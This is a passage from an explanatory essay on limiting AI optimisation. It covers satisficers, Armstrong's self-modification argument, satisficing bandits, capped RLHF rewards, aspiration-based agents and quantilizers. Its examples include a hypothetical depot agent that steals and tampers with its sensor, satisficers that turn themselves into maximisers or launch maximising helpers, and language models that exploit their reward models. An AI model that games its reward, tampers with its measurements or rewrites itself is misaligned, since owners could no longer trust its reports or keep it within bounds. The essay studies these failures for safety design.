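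In the discussion of the summary, some readers proposed limiting the agent's computing time, energy and working area. Another argued that an agent that understands "make ten paperclips" should also understand an order to do nothing else and leave the world as it was. That is probably true, but understanding an order does not make the agent pursue it. The designer still has to put the restriction into the objective, and penalties for changing the world create other problems.

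A simpler proposal in the same discussion is to let the agent treat a certainty of 89 to 95 per cent as enough. This stops the recounting, but it also turns the agent into a satisficer, because it now accepts any plan that makes it sufficiently sure.

### Armstrong's argument about satisficers

*Satisficers want to become maximisers*, by the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong (2011), begins with an advantage of satisficing. A satisficer that wants an expected nine paperclips can stop making and counting them once it is 90 per cent sure it has made ten. But if it can modify itself, it can also reach its target easily by turning itself into a maximiser.

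The argument rests on an inequality:

$$\mathbb{E}[U \mid \text{an agent maximises } U] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}[U \mid \text{an agent satisfices } U]$$

A maximiser always takes the decision with the highest expected payoff, while an equally capable satisficer sometimes takes a worse one. If some strategy would meet the satisficer's target, handing the job to a maximiser would meet it too. Rewriting a few lines of its own code may be easier than working out the strategy, so the satisficer may well turn itself into a maximiser. Armstrong concludes that, without very good rules against this, people should assume satisficers are as likely to be dangerous as maximisers.

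A reader called BruceyB supplied a case in which a satisficer can meet its target only by rewriting itself. Sally, a satisficer with a target of nine paperclips, enters a game show that starts with a coin toss. If she loses the toss, she gets eight paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her nine, and she gets ten if she refuses. As a satisficer she would accept the nine, so before the toss her expected total is 8.5, which is below her target. As a maximiser she would hold out for the ten, which raises her expected total to exactly 9, so she turns herself into a maximiser before the toss.

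The example works because the target is barely reachable. With a target of 8.5, Sally could stay as she is. She could also avoid rewriting herself by committing in advance to refuse the nine. Armstrong concludes from this that a satisficer which chooses whole strategies already behaves like a maximiser, which is true when only one strategy reaches the target. When several do, as another reader pointed out, the agent can still use its original rule to choose among them.

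The word "want" in Armstrong's title is therefore too strong for most cases. Armstrong says in the discussion that a satisficer is indifferent between options above its threshold and needs some way to break the tie. The inequality shows only that becoming a maximiser is an acceptable plan, as plan D is for the depot agent, not that the satisficer will choose it. The argument also assumes that the agent can easily create or become a maximiser and, as Armstrong notes, that other agents do not penalise it for doing so.

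A satisficer may do much the same damage by delegating. One reader describes a satisficer that builds a maximising helper to gather resources, reaches its target and leaves the helper running. The depot agent could start a purchasing program and instruct it to buy as many parts as possible. The depot would soon hold 90 units, but the program would keep buying. No rule about the agent's own code would prevent this, and software agents that can start other programs could do it.

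Requiring the satisficer to stay satisfied does not solve the problem either. Armstrong replies that if its expected payoff must never fall below the threshold again, the agent can reach the threshold and then blind itself or switch itself off. It would then receive no information that could lower its expectation.

The most important objection is that Armstrong's satisficer puts the limit in a separate stopping rule and leaves its utility $u$ unlimited. One reader noted that such an agent would be content with a $10^{-100}$ chance of making $10^{101}$ paperclips, because the expected number is ten. An agent that maximises $\mathbb{E}[\min(u, 9)]$ would reject this gamble and make nine paperclips. It would also gain nothing from becoming an unlimited paperclip maximiser, since paperclips beyond the ninth add nothing to its capped utility.

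Armstrong accepts this but points out that such an agent is already a maximiser with a bounded payoff. Both sides came to agree that the debate was partly about words, but designers still have to choose where to put the limit. An agent with the limit outside its payoff can stop but may accept dangerous plans, while one with the limit inside its payoff rejects plans that are unlikely to succeed but may never stop making sure it has reached the limit. Giving a lower payoff for eleven paperclips than for ten would give the agent a reason to avoid overshooting, which is the idea behind target ranges and set points.

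Another reader suggested that an agent with a modest target would avoid seizing power, because doing so would provoke opposition and might lead to its defeat. A probability maximiser would count that risk against a plan. But weaker opposition would deter it less, and the risk would not deter it at all if nobody could stop it from seizing what it needs.

### Learning which options are good enough

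The agents in these arguments already know their options' expected rewards. Learning agents have to discover them, a problem researchers often study with multi-armed bandits. In these problems, named after slot machines, an agent repeatedly picks one of several "arms", each of which gives a random reward with an unknown average. The agent has to balance trying arms to learn about them against using those that have given high rewards. Researchers usually measure its performance by regret, the expected reward it has lost by not choosing the best arm every time.

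Reverdy and colleagues define eight objectives for this problem by combining three two-way choices. The threshold is either low enough to admit several arms or high enough to admit only the best. The objective either requires certainty that the chosen arm is good enough or allows some doubt $\delta$. "Good enough" refers either to an arm's average reward or to the chance that a single reward reaches a given level.

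Suppose the depot agent must learn about three suppliers, whose deliveries follow a bell curve. Ordinary regret measures how far a supplier's average falls below the best supplier's, while satisficing regret measures only how far it falls below the threshold, here 90. Satisficing regret also becomes zero once the agent is sure enough of its choice.

| Supplier | Average delivery | Standard deviation | Ordinary regret per order | Satisficing regret per order | Chance of at least 90 units |
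|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| X | 60 | 10 | 40 | 30 | 0.1% |
| Y | 92 | 1 | 8 | 0 | 97.7% |
| Z | 100 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 69.1% |

An agent that judges suppliers by their averages can settle on Y or Z. If each order must bring in at least 90 units, Y is much better, even though its average is lower. This second objective is a learning version of the probability maximiser's goal, but the agent may accept any supplier whose chance of success is high enough.

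If the threshold rises to 95, only supplier Z has a satisfactory average, so the agent has to find the best supplier, as a maximiser would. The same is true whenever the threshold lies between the values of the best and second-best options.

Reverdy and colleagues show that an agent must keep exploring if it demands certainty that it has met its threshold, even when the threshold is low. Its regret then grows at least in proportion to the logarithm of the number of choices it makes. Like Bostrom's paperclip counter, it never has enough evidence to stop. An agent that accepts some doubt can stop exploring after a finite time, and its total regret can stay finite. The number of trials it needs grows roughly with $\log(1/\delta)/\epsilon^2$, where $\delta$ is the permitted doubt and $\epsilon$ is the gap it has to detect. Reducing the permitted doubt from 5 per cent to 0.5 per cent requires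 about 1.8 times as many trials, and halving the gap requires four times as many.

Tamatsukuri and Takahashi (2018), in *Guaranteed satisficing and finite regret*, analyse a simple learning rule called risk-sensitive satisficing. Each reward is 0 or 1, and the agent has an aspiration level $R$ for an arm's average reward. It always picks the arm with the highest value of

$$RS_i = n_i(E_i - R)$$

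where $n_i$ is the number of times it has tried arm $i$ and $E_i$ is the average reward so far. In one of their examples, the first arm has averaged 0.4 over seven tries and the second 0.6 over two. With an aspiration level of 0.7, both arms fall short. Their values are −2.1 and −0.2, so the agent picks the less familiar second arm. With an aspiration level of 0.3, both are good enough and their values are 0.7 and 0.6. The agent now picks the first arm, which has paid less but has a longer record.

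Tamatsukuri and Takahashi prove that if at least one arm's true average exceeds the aspiration level $R$, the agent eventually chooses only satisfactory arms. They also prove that ordinary regret stays below a finite limit, but this result assumes that $R$ lies exactly midway between the averages of the best and second-best arms. If those averages are 0.8 and 0.7, $R$ must be 0.75. If $R$ is 0.6 instead, the agent may settle on the second-best arm and lose 0.1 per choice for as long as it runs.

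Finite regret looks better than logarithmic growth, the minimum for ordinary bandit algorithms, but the comparison is uneven because someone has to give this agent a threshold that depends on the two highest average rewards. Tamatsukuri and Takahashi acknowledge that their proof uses some approximations, and they check the predicted limit in simulations.

Shinriki, Kono and Takahashi (2026), in *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting*, gave a new interpretation of the same rule. Bayesian learners start with a prior, an initial estimate that evidence gradually overrides. Writing $S$ for the aspiration level, $\bar{r}_i$ for an arm's average reward so far and $\rho_i$ for its share of all trials, they show that the agent behaves as if its estimate of the arm were

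$$q_i = (1 - \rho_i)\,S + \rho_i\,\bar{r}_i$$

The aspiration level takes the place of the prior, so the agent in effect assumes that an arm it has hardly tried is just good enough. The agent weights an arm's average reward by that arm's share of all trials, so the weight falls as it uses other arms. Shinriki and colleagues call the resulting effect pseudo-forgetting. Suppose an agent with an aspiration level of 0.6 has used an arm for half of its first 100 trials and received an average of 0.2, which gives an estimate of 0.4. If it then ignores the arm until trial 1,000, the estimate rises to 0.58, although the agent has discarded no data and learned nothing new about the arm. Their simulations show the same drift back to the aspiration level.

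They also tested an aspiration level that was out of reach. In 1,000 simulated runs, the agent had eight arms with randomly chosen averages and a fixed level of 1.0, which an arm could meet only by succeeding every time. The agent never settled on an arm, and its regret grew linearly. Lowering the level in response to evidence reduced the regret to below that of another satisficing algorithm, but the finite-regret proof does not cover a changing level.

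An unreachable target can thus remove the stopping point that made satisficing attractive. Endless exploration is inefficient in a bandit problem, but it could be dangerous in the depot, where the agent may eventually find plan D. Shinriki and colleagues connect their rule with foraging studies, in which animals tend to prefer variable food sources when they expect too little food and reliable ones when they are better fed. A satisficer below its target may likewise take risks that it would refuse if it had enough.

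These studies measure learning efficiency, or how quickly a satisficer can find an option above its threshold. They provide no evidence that the option will be safe, because in a bandit problem the reward is the real objective, no arm is harmful, and pulling one has no side effects. A supplier that made the sensor display 10,000 units without delivering any would count as an excellent arm.

### Capped rewards in language-model training

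Experiments with language models come closer to testing safety, because the reward is a proxy that training can exploit. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers collect people's choices between pairs of responses and train a reward model to predict those choices. They then train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly.

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, tested whether limiting those scores would help. Their main experiments used Gemma2-2B, a small language model from Google, and about 33,000 training examples. The reward model scored the preferred response higher in about 70 per cent of test pairs, so it was a fairly rough proxy. They trained with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common method in which a second network, the critic, learns to predict future reward. Another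 language model, DeepSeek-V3, judged how often the trained model's responses were better than the starting model's.

One test used the capped payoff in its plainest form. Whenever the reward model gave a score $r$, training used $\min(r, 5)$. Lower ceilings reduced the proxy score and improved the judge's verdict. Fu and colleagues then developed a smoother method, Preference as Reward (PAR):

$$r_{\text{RL}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r - r_{\text{ref}})}}$$

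Here $r_{\text{ref}}$ is the score of a reference response from the starting model. A response with the same score as the reference earns a reward of 0.5, one that scores 2 points higher earns 0.88, and one that scores 5 points higher earns 0.993. No response can earn more than 1. The reward is the reward model's estimate of the probability that a person would prefer the new response to the reference, so PAR resembles the probability maximiser's objective.

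The table gives results after one pass through the training data. The win rate is against the starting model, corrected for judges' tendency to prefer longer answers.

| Training reward | Win rate | Average response length |
|---|---:|---:|
| Starting model, for comparison | 50.00% | 899 |
| Unshaped score | 0.10% | 2,008 |
| Clip: score kept within one standard deviation of its running average | 0.00% | 3,096 |
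| Minmax: score rescaled between its running lowest and highest values | 66.98% | 1,159 |
| PAR | 70.81% | 1,207 |

With the unshaped reward, the proxy score kept rising while the responses became so bad that they almost never won. PAR prevented this collapse. On MT-Bench, another test of response quality, the model trained with PAR scored 5.06, compared with 4.56 for the starting model and 1.93 for the model trained with the unshaped reward.

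Clip failed even though it limits the reward, so limits alone are not enough. One possible reason is that its limits depend on the running average, so the ceiling rises as the model learns to get inflated scores. But Minmax also has moving limits and worked well, so this cannot be the whole explanation. Fu and colleagues conclude that a reward should rise quickly at first and then level off gradually.

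The 2026 revision of the paper also compares PAR with unshaped rewards on a second dataset and four base models. Without PAR, Gemma2-9B began to exploit the reward model after about 1,500 steps, and its win rate later fell to zero. With PAR, it remained stable. Llama3.1-8B also collapsed without PAR but kept a win rate above 60 per cent with it. Qwen3-4B-Base showed no clear collapse under either reward. To check the automated judge, two of the researchers rated 200 examples from the Gemma2-2B runs. They gave the PAR-trained model win rates of 70.0 and 71.5 per cent, close to the judge's 68.5.

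This is good evidence that a suitable cap can prevent a severe form of overoptimisation, but weaker evidence that the cap changes the model's goals. Very large rewards make the critic's predictions unstable, which leads to overly aggressive updates, and Fu and colleagues believe that much of PAR's benefit comes from preventing this. The benefit was smaller with a training method that has no separate critic, which supports their explanation. PAR also did little to improve the best model found during training. Mainly, it kept the model good for longer, which gave developers more time to stop training.

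The shape of the reward reduces the incentive to exploit the reward model's errors. Suppose an honest answer scores 3 points above the reference, and a padded, worse answer scores 10 points above it because the reward model favours length. With unshaped rewards, padding adds 7 points, more than twice what the honest answer gains over the reference. Under PAR, the honest answer raises the reward from 0.5 to 0.953, and padding adds only 0.047. A modest penalty for departing from the starting model could outweigh that. Without such a penalty, the padded answer still earns more under PAR, and with a hard ceiling of 3 points above the reference the two answers would tie, as plans C and D do in the depot.

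## Aiming for a range instead of a maximum

With a cap, an agent gains nothing from extra units but also loses nothing by adding them. A target range makes overshooting a miss too. An agent that aims for 80 to 110 units misses its target whether it expects to bring in 60 or 10,000.

*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer et al., 2024) shows how an agent can meet such targets one step at a time. The paper comes from SatisfIA, a project of about 15 part-time volunteers that Jobst Heitzig leads at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research. One of the project's examples of a suitable goal is to keep global warming between zero and two degrees without reducing global GDP.

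### What counts as meeting the target

The user first picks one or more measures, such as apples in the kitchen or money spent. Each action changes each measure by some amount $f$, and the sum of the changes is the total. Nothing in the method assumes that a higher total is better. The user then specifies an aspiration set $\mathcal{E}_0$, and a policy $\pi$ succeeds if its expected totals fall inside:

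$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} f(s_{t-1}, a_t, s_t)\right] \in \mathcal{E}_0$$

The aspiration set is an interval when there is one measure. When there are several, it must be a convex region, which means that a straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. For example, an order for ten pieces of fruit, in any mix of apples and oranges, for at most ten euros in total describes a convex set in three measures (apples, oranges and total price). The agent never combines the measures into a single score, so nobody has to decide how many euros an orange is worth.

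Because the condition applies to the average, an agent can meet it through extreme actions. Heitzig, Dima and Fischer (2024), in *Formal framework, basic algorithm*, prove that an agent can meet an exact target for the expected total whenever the target lies between the lowest and highest expected totals available. In their first proof, the agent either maximises the measure throughout or minimises it throughout, with probabilities chosen so that the average equals the target. They add that this policy would be catastrophic for safety. For example, an agent told to restore the pre-industrial temperature might choose at random between causing an ice age and causing a runaway greenhouse effect. Their algorithm is meant to reach the same average through moderate actions.

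### The algorithm with one measure

Their example is a household robot that shops for apples. It can stay at home, walk to the market, or take public transport, which has a two-thirds chance of arriving before the market closes. At the market it can buy one or two packs of three apples. Suppose the household wants an expected total of 2 to 3 apples.

The robot works backwards from the end of the day to find the lowest and highest expected total it could still reach after each action. It then shifts the target interval to fit within each action's range, moving it as little as possible and shrinking it only if it is wider than the range.

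| Action | Reachable expected total | Target after shifting and shrinking |
|---|---:|---:|
| Walk | 3 to 6 | 3 to 4 |
| Take public transport | 2 to 4 | 2 to 3 |
| Stay at home | 0 | 0 |

Next, the robot picks a candidate action by any rule. If it picks public transport, which already fits the target, it takes it. If it picks walking, which would overshoot on average, it mixes in an action that undershoots, here staying at home. The robot gives the candidate the highest probability that keeps the whole mixture inside the target. For walking, that is 75 per cent, which turns the interval from 3 to 4 into one from 2.25 to 3.

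After acting, the robot adjusts its target to its new situation. Suppose it took public transport. The middle of its target, 2.5, was a quarter of the way up that action's range of 2 to 4. If the robot reaches the market, where it can get 3 to 6 apples, a quarter of the way up is 3.75, so the new target is 3.25 to 4.25, the same width as before. If it arrives too late, the only possible target is zero. The probability-weighted average of these two targets is 2.17 to 2.83, which is inside the original target.

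At the market, the robot repeats these steps. If its free choice is one pack, it buys one pack with a probability of 11/12 and two packs otherwise. Over the whole day, it gets no apples a third of the time, three apples 61 per cent of the time and six apples 6 per cent. The average is 2.17, as guaranteed, but on more than a third of days the household gets a number well outside the range it asked for.

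The robot needs the results that a maximiser and a minimiser would achieve, because these mark the ends of each range, even though it never tries to get as many apples as it can. Heitzig, Dima and Fischer note that in the version with an exact target, if the target lies outside the range of the chosen action, the agent has to settle for one end of that range and from then on behaves exactly like a maximiser or a minimiser. They suggest using two less extreme policies to mark the ends instead.

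### Several measures

With two or more measures, the set of reachable averages is a many-sided shape that takes a lot of computation to find. Dima and colleagues replace it with a simplex, a shape with $d+1$ corners for $d$ measures, such as a triangle for two measures or a tetrahedron for three. Each corner represents the expected totals from one reference policy. The simplex covers only part of what is reachable, but the agent can reach any point inside it by mixing the reference policies.

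The rest of the method works much as before. The agent shifts and shrinks the aspiration set to fit inside each action's simplex. It picks one action freely and one counterweight action in the direction of each corner, then solves a small optimisation problem to make the freely chosen action as likely as possible. To find reference policies, it picks a point inside the aspiration set and generates policies aimed in different directions until their results surround that point.

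A measure can also record whether an event happens, so the user can ask for a probability of at least 95 per cent that the parts arrive and at most 1 per cent that a supplier goes bankrupt. One-sided thresholds are another special case, in which the upper end of the interval is the highest total available. Even then, the agent may not maximise, because the upper end of the interval it passes on can be below the new maximum.

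### The guarantee and its price

If the agent's model of the world is correct and the aspiration set overlaps the starting simplex, the expected totals are guaranteed to fall within the aspiration set. Dima and colleagues prove that suitable reference policies exist for every reachable target. The proof works backwards from the last step. Mixing and passing on each preserve the average, so the whole chain does too.

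The preparation takes time proportional to the number of possible combinations of a state, an action and a next state. After that, each decision takes time proportional to the number of actions and, when the aspiration set is a simplex, at most to the fourth power of the number of measures. Going from three measures to six could make a decision 16 times slower. This is little computation for a planning algorithm, but realistic tasks have astronomically many states. *Outlook*, a short sketch from the same project, proposes splitting a big task into a hierarchy of smaller ones, each with its own aspiration set.

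The guarantee also requires that the world never return to an earlier state. A designer can meet this condition by adding a clock to the description of each state. A depot with 1,000 possible stock levels then has 30,000 states over a 30-day month, one for each stock level on each day.

A much bigger assumption is that the algorithm has a correct model of its environment. If public transport reaches the market only one time in three, the shopping robot's average falls from 2.17 apples to 1.08, below its target, and the algorithm would not detect the error during the trip. The guarantee also covers only what the user chose to measure. If that is the depot's sensor reading, the guarantee applies to the average reading, not to the quantity the sensor is meant to measure.

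### Spending the leftover freedom

Usually only one or a few policies maximise a payoff, whereas a great many can put its average within a range. SatisfIA's main idea is to use this freedom for safety. The agent can choose its candidate actions by secondary criteria unrelated to the task, and the mixing step will still keep the average within the range.

Dima and colleagues describe several criteria. One is low variance, so that the total is usually close to its average. The agent could also prefer actions that improve an imperfect model, or actions close to a default policy that it learned by watching people. Quantilizers also stay close to a default policy.

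Their most original criterion is disordering potential, which measures how unpredictable the agent could make the future if it malfunctioned or tried to. Its value in a state $s$ is

$$H(s) = \log_2 \sum_{a} 2^{H(s,a)}$$

where $H(s,a)$ is the average unpredictability still available after action $a$, including the uncertainty about what $a$ leads to. If the depot agent can choose between four plans with certain outcomes, its disordering potential is 2 bits. If it obtains a password that opens up 60 more such plans, the figure rises to 6 bits. An agent that avoids high values therefore has a reason not to take the password, even if it has no intention of misusing it.

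Criteria that consider only the next step can backfire. Suppose the depot has to gain 20 pallets in a week, and the agent can order or return up to 8 a day. A seemingly moderate rule, which keeps the remaining target near the middle of what is still reachable, makes the agent order 8 pallets on each of the first two days and 4 on the third. A rule that prefers small orders makes it do nothing for four days, then order 4, 8 and 8. Under both rules, the agent places the largest possible order on two days. Criteria that look further ahead avoid some of these problems, but the agent has to predict its own later choices to compute them.

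Dima and colleagues advise against following any of these criteria strictly, since a safety score is also a proxy. They suggest choosing actions with probability proportional to $e^{-\beta g(a)}$, where $g(a)$ is the action's combined penalty and $\beta$ sets the strictness, so that actions with worse scores are less likely. If $\beta$ is 3, an action with a penalty one point higher than another's is 5 per cent as likely to be chosen. If $\beta$ is 10, it is about 0.005 per cent as likely, and the agent nearly maximises its safety score.

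### The depot agent with a range of 80 to 110

In the depot, plan C displays 100 units and meets the target. An agent that does nothing (plan A) 99 per cent of the time and otherwise picks plan D also meets the target on average, because 1 per cent of 10,000 is 100. This mixture has a mean true value of −10, compared with 90 for plan C. An agent that followed it every day for a year would have a 97 per cent chance of carrying out the theft at least once.

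The algorithm can arrive at such mixtures. The table shows what it does for each free choice and counterweight.

| Free choice | Counterweight | Resulting odds | Average display | Mean true value |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| C | none needed | C always | 100 | 90 |
| A | C | A 20%, C 80% | 80 | 72 |
| A | D | A 99.2%, D 0.8% | 80 | −8 |
| B | C | B 50%, C 50% | 80 | 75 |
| B | D | B 99.8%, D 0.2% | 80 | 58 |
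| D | A | D 1.1%, A 98.9% | 110 | −11 |
| D | B | D 0.5%, B 99.5% | 110 | 55 |

The range does give some protection. Plan D can never have a probability above 1.1 per cent, because anything higher would push the average over 110. If the agent were equally likely to draw any of its candidates, it would carry out plan D on about one day in 300, compared with one day in 100 for the human manager and every day for a maximiser.

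This protection works only if cheating pushes the reading outside the range. If the agent could make the sensor display exactly 95 while the depot stood empty, it could do so every day and still meet its target. And if plan D did a million points of damage instead of a thousand, a 1 per cent probability would be far too high.

So much of the safety has to come from the secondary criteria. Requiring low variance rules out the mixture of A and D, whose total has a standard deviation of about 995 units, but it does not rule out the modest tampering, which produces the same displayed figure every time. The disordering potential criterion might keep the agent from gaining access to the sensor's software. The owners could also require a second measure, such as suppliers' losses, to stay near zero. That would help with this particular theft, but it again relies on somebody having thought of the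 harm beforehand.

Aiming for a range avoids Bostrom's endless checking. In the discussion of *Aspiration-based Q-learning*, a reader worried that a powerful agent would go to unreasonable lengths to maximise its chance of harvesting the right number of apples. Heitzig replied that the agent's objective depends only on the average, not on that probability. A depot agent that is 99 per cent sure it has 90 units has an expected total of at least 89.1, which is well inside the range, so a recount would gain it nothing. The problem would return if the agent minimised variance strictly, which is a good reason to apply that criterion softly.

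### What the tests have measured

Dima and colleagues tested how long it takes to find reference policies. They ran 1,000 simulations for each number of measures from one to eight, in randomly generated worlds with ten steps and about a million possible endings. On average, the search needed fewer than $2d+1$ candidate policies for $d$ measures, so fewer than 17 for eight. The target was 5 on every measure, in the middle of a scale from 0 to 10, which is probably easy to reach. In one illustrated run on a five-by-five grid with two measures, the aspiration set shrinks steadily to a point inside the original target.

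These tests cover how much computation the method needs and whether it works as designed. They cannot show whether an aspiration-based agent is safer than a maximiser, because the test worlds contain random numbers, with no sensor to tamper with and nobody to harm.

Learning agents have had more trouble. *Aspiration-based Q-learning* describes an internship that Heitzig supervised in 2023, before the project turned to planning with a known model. The agents had to learn the ends of each range from experience. The results were promising in bandit problems, but the agents missed their targets in more complex settings, including a boat race and a grid.

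The post explains that a maximiser only needs to rank its actions correctly, while an agent that aims for a particular average needs accurate estimates of what they are worth. Suppose two actions are worth 60 and 100, but the agent believes they are worth 30 and 50. A maximiser still picks the better one. An agent aiming for an average of 40 chooses between them with a fair coin and gets an average of 80.

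A simpler rule, which subtracts each reward from the remaining target, was more stable in the tests but can set a target the agent cannot reach. An agent with a target of 10 that receives a reward of 15 is left with a target of −5, and it may have no way to lose 5. When the agent learned the ends of the ranges separately and trained for a million steps instead of 100,000, rescaling the target did as well as the simpler rule in the boat race and in one bandit problem, but not on the grid.

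SatisfIA has not followed this up with published tests on harder problems. Dima and colleagues issued a slightly corrected version of their paper in February 2025, but the project's page lists no test results. The project's ongoing series of posts, *Aspiration-based, non-maximizing AI agent designs* (Heitzig, 2024), had only five entries by November 2025.

In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Heitzig and Potham (2025) take a different approach from Heitzig's earlier papers. They give the agent a measure of how many goals people can achieve and have it favour actions that raise this measure, without always choosing the action that raises it most. In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) consider using such a measure as a limit instead, for example by requiring that human power never falls, but they point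 out that there may be no available policy that satisfies this requirement. They limit maximisation because their measure almost certainly misses something important about power, which full maximisation might drive to a bad extreme. They leave empirical tests of this approach to a companion paper.

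## Staying close to ordinary behaviour: quantilizers and divergence penalties

A target range of 80 to 110 units made the depot agent unlikely to choose plan D, but only because plan D overshot the range. Quantilizers and divergence penalties discourage unusual plans more directly. They keep the agent's choices close to a base distribution, here what a human manager would do, while still letting it improve on that behaviour.

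### How a quantilizer chooses

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantilizer in a 2016 workshop paper. A quantilizer ranks the actions in the base distribution by expected payoff, keeps the best fraction $q$ of the probability, and draws an action at random from what it has kept. It copies the base distribution when $q = 1$ and approaches a maximiser over the actions in that distribution as $q$ shrinks towards zero.

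With $q = 0.3$, the depot agent starts with the plan that has the highest sensor payoff and works down until the base probabilities total 30 per cent. This selects plan D (the theft and tampering, 1 per cent) and plan C (the careful order, 29 per cent). Dividing each probability by 0.3 gives plan D 3.3 per cent and plan C 96.7 per cent. With $q = 0.1$, the agent keeps plan D and only 9 of plan C's 29 percentage points, so plan D's probability rises to 10 per cent.

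The division by $q$ is also the source of the safety guarantee. If $\pi_0(a)$ is an action's base probability and $\pi_q(a)$ its probability under the quantilizer, then

$$\pi_q(a) \le \frac{\pi_0(a)}{q}$$

Now let $c(a) \ge 0$ be the harm that each action does. Multiplying both sides by the harm and adding up over all actions gives

$$\sum_a \pi_q(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_a \pi_0(a)\,c(a)$$

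A quantilizer's expected harm is at most $1/q$ times that of its reference distribution, and this holds even if nobody knows what the harm is or which actions cause it. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that a 0.1-quantilizer does at most 10 times the expected harm of its reference distribution, and a 0.01-quantilizer at most 100 times. In the depot, only plan D does harm, and it loses 1,000 points compared with doing nothing. The manager's expected harm is therefore 10 points a day. The quantilizer's is 33 with $q = 0.3$ and 100 with $q = 0.1$. Both figures equal the limit because plan D always ranks first.

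Taylor also showed that no other rule with the same protection has a higher expected payoff. If a rule made some action more than $1/q$ times as likely as the base distribution does, and only that action caused harm, the expected harm would exceed the limit. The probability of each action $a$ can therefore be at most $\pi_0(a)/q$. A quantilizer maximises expected payoff under this constraint by giving actions their maximum probability, starting with the highest-ranked, until the probabilities sum to 1.

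An agent can get similar protection by drawing $n$ plans from the base distribution and carrying out the one with the highest payoff, since no plan can become more than $n$ times as likely. With two draws, the depot agent's mean true value was 51.2, compared with 56.2 for a 0.5-quantilizer, which has the same limit on harm.

MIRI argues that quantilizers also address Armstrong's worry that a satisficer might turn itself into a maximiser. Handing the job to a maximiser is a good way to reach a threshold, but not necessarily a good way to quantilize. If a human manager would hand the job to a maximiser one time in a million, a 0.1-quantilizer would do so at most one time in 100,000.

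### How small to make q

| $q$ | Mean sensor payoff | Chance of plan D | Mean true value |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 (the manager) | 159 | 1% | 46.1 |
| 0.8 | 199 | 1.25% | 57.6 |
| 0.5 | 282 | 2% | 56.2 |
| 0.3 | 430 | 3.3% | 53.7 |
| 0.1 | 1,090 | 10% | −19.0 |
| 0.01 | 10,000 | 100% | −1,000 |

The best setting is 0.8, which only rules out the days when the manager would have stayed idle. Below about 0.25, the owners would be better off with the manager. As with extra draws, they could not tell this from the sensor average, because it would still be rising.

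Choosing $q$ well requires knowing how often the reference does serious harm. If the owners will accept at most a one-in-a-thousand chance of theft, no value of $q$ works, because this manager already steals ten times that often. If the manager stole only one day in 10,000, a 0.1-quantilizer would just meet the requirement.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) illustrates the appeal with a heap of apples, one of them rotten. Someone who picks an apple at random will very probably get a good one without inspecting any, provided the heap is large. But if the rotten apple looks the most delicious, picking at random from the best-looking tenth makes them ten times as likely to get it.

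Even a trustworthy reference can make a poor base distribution if its good results depend on harms and benefits that cancel out. Suppose an ordinary plan does 1,000 points of expected harm and 1,050 of expected good. A 0.1-quantilizer may do up to 10,000 points of expected harm, with no guarantee that the good will also grow. Carey (2019) shows in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?* that the quantilizer's guarantee on true performance holds if the proxy can underrate an action only by a limited amount. Without that limit, the quantilizer may discard the actions whose unmeasured benefits made the demonstrations good, and only plain imitation still has a guarantee.

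Quantilizers are best suited to tasks that people already do fairly well. If one human plan in a million would solve a hard problem, the agent needs a $q$ of about one in a million to find it reliably, and the guarantee then only limits expected harm to a million times the base's.

### Many decisions in a row

The guarantee covers only one draw. If an agent quantilizes each of $n$ decisions separately, a particular sequence of actions can become $(1/q)^n$ times as likely as under the base distribution. With $q = 0.5$ and 20 decisions, this factor is about a million.

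Whether this matters depends on the kind of harm. If the total harm is the sum of the harm from each action, it stays within $1/q$ times the base's total, however many decisions there are. But some harms come only from a combination of actions. Twenty routine orders might together empty a supplier's warehouse just before a competitor needs the stock. If the manager would place that exact series of orders one time in a million, a 0.5-quantilizer that chooses order by order could place it every time while staying within its limit on each order.

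The agent can avoid this by quantilizing whole plans, so that the factor of $1/q$ applies to the full sequence, but it then performs worse. For example, if an agent makes 100 independent decisions whose payoffs follow a bell curve, choosing from the top tenth each time gains an average of about 1.75 standard deviations per decision, while choosing from the top tenth of complete plans gains only about 0.18. In a long enough task, a quantilizer over whole plans is hardly better per decision than its reference.

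Repeating ordinary decisions also increases the risk. With $q = 0.3$, the depot agent has a 64 per cent chance of stealing at least once in 30 days, compared with 26 per cent for the manager. MIRI lists poor behaviour in repeated games among the method's known weaknesses.

### Quantilizers in three simulated games

Carey tested quantilizers in three environments where the agent received a misleading proxy.

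| Environment | Proxy the agent received | True objective | Demonstrations | What the proxy maximiser did |
|---|---|---|---:|---|
| Mountain Car | distance to the right | reach the finish quickly | 901 | stayed on the right-hand hill |
| Hopper, a one-legged robot | forward lean | stay up and move forward | 3,835 | leaned over and fell |
| Video Pinball | game score | score without trapping the ball | 380 | trapped the ball between two bumpers |

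People played each game to provide demonstrations. Carey ranked the demonstrations by proxy reward and trained neural networks to imitate the top fraction $q$, with $q$ as low as 0.01. Each setting had five training runs.

The quantilizers got a higher true reward than the proxy maximiser in all three games. Compared with a network that imitated all the demonstrations, the 0.01-quantilizer did much better in Hopper, but the quantilizers did somewhat worse in the other two games. Oddly, one of those two, Video Pinball, was the only game where the theory's guarantee applied, because its proxy could never underestimate a policy's true reward.

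This is modest support. It shows that imitating people protects an agent from some bad proxies, and that selecting the best demonstrations sometimes helps further. The networks only approximated the quantilizer. A network that copies good play imperfectly can take actions no player would, and the guarantee does not cover those actions.

### Paying for each departure

A divergence penalty allows the agent to depart from the base distribution at a price. The usual price is the KL divergence, here with natural logarithms:

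$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_a \pi(a)\ln\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)}$$

It is zero when the two policies are the same, and its unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. The agent picks the policy with the highest value of

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[u] - D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

where $u$ is the payoff and $\lambda$ is the weight on it. The solution has a simple form, which Marklund and colleagues derive along the way to a result about limited optimisation:

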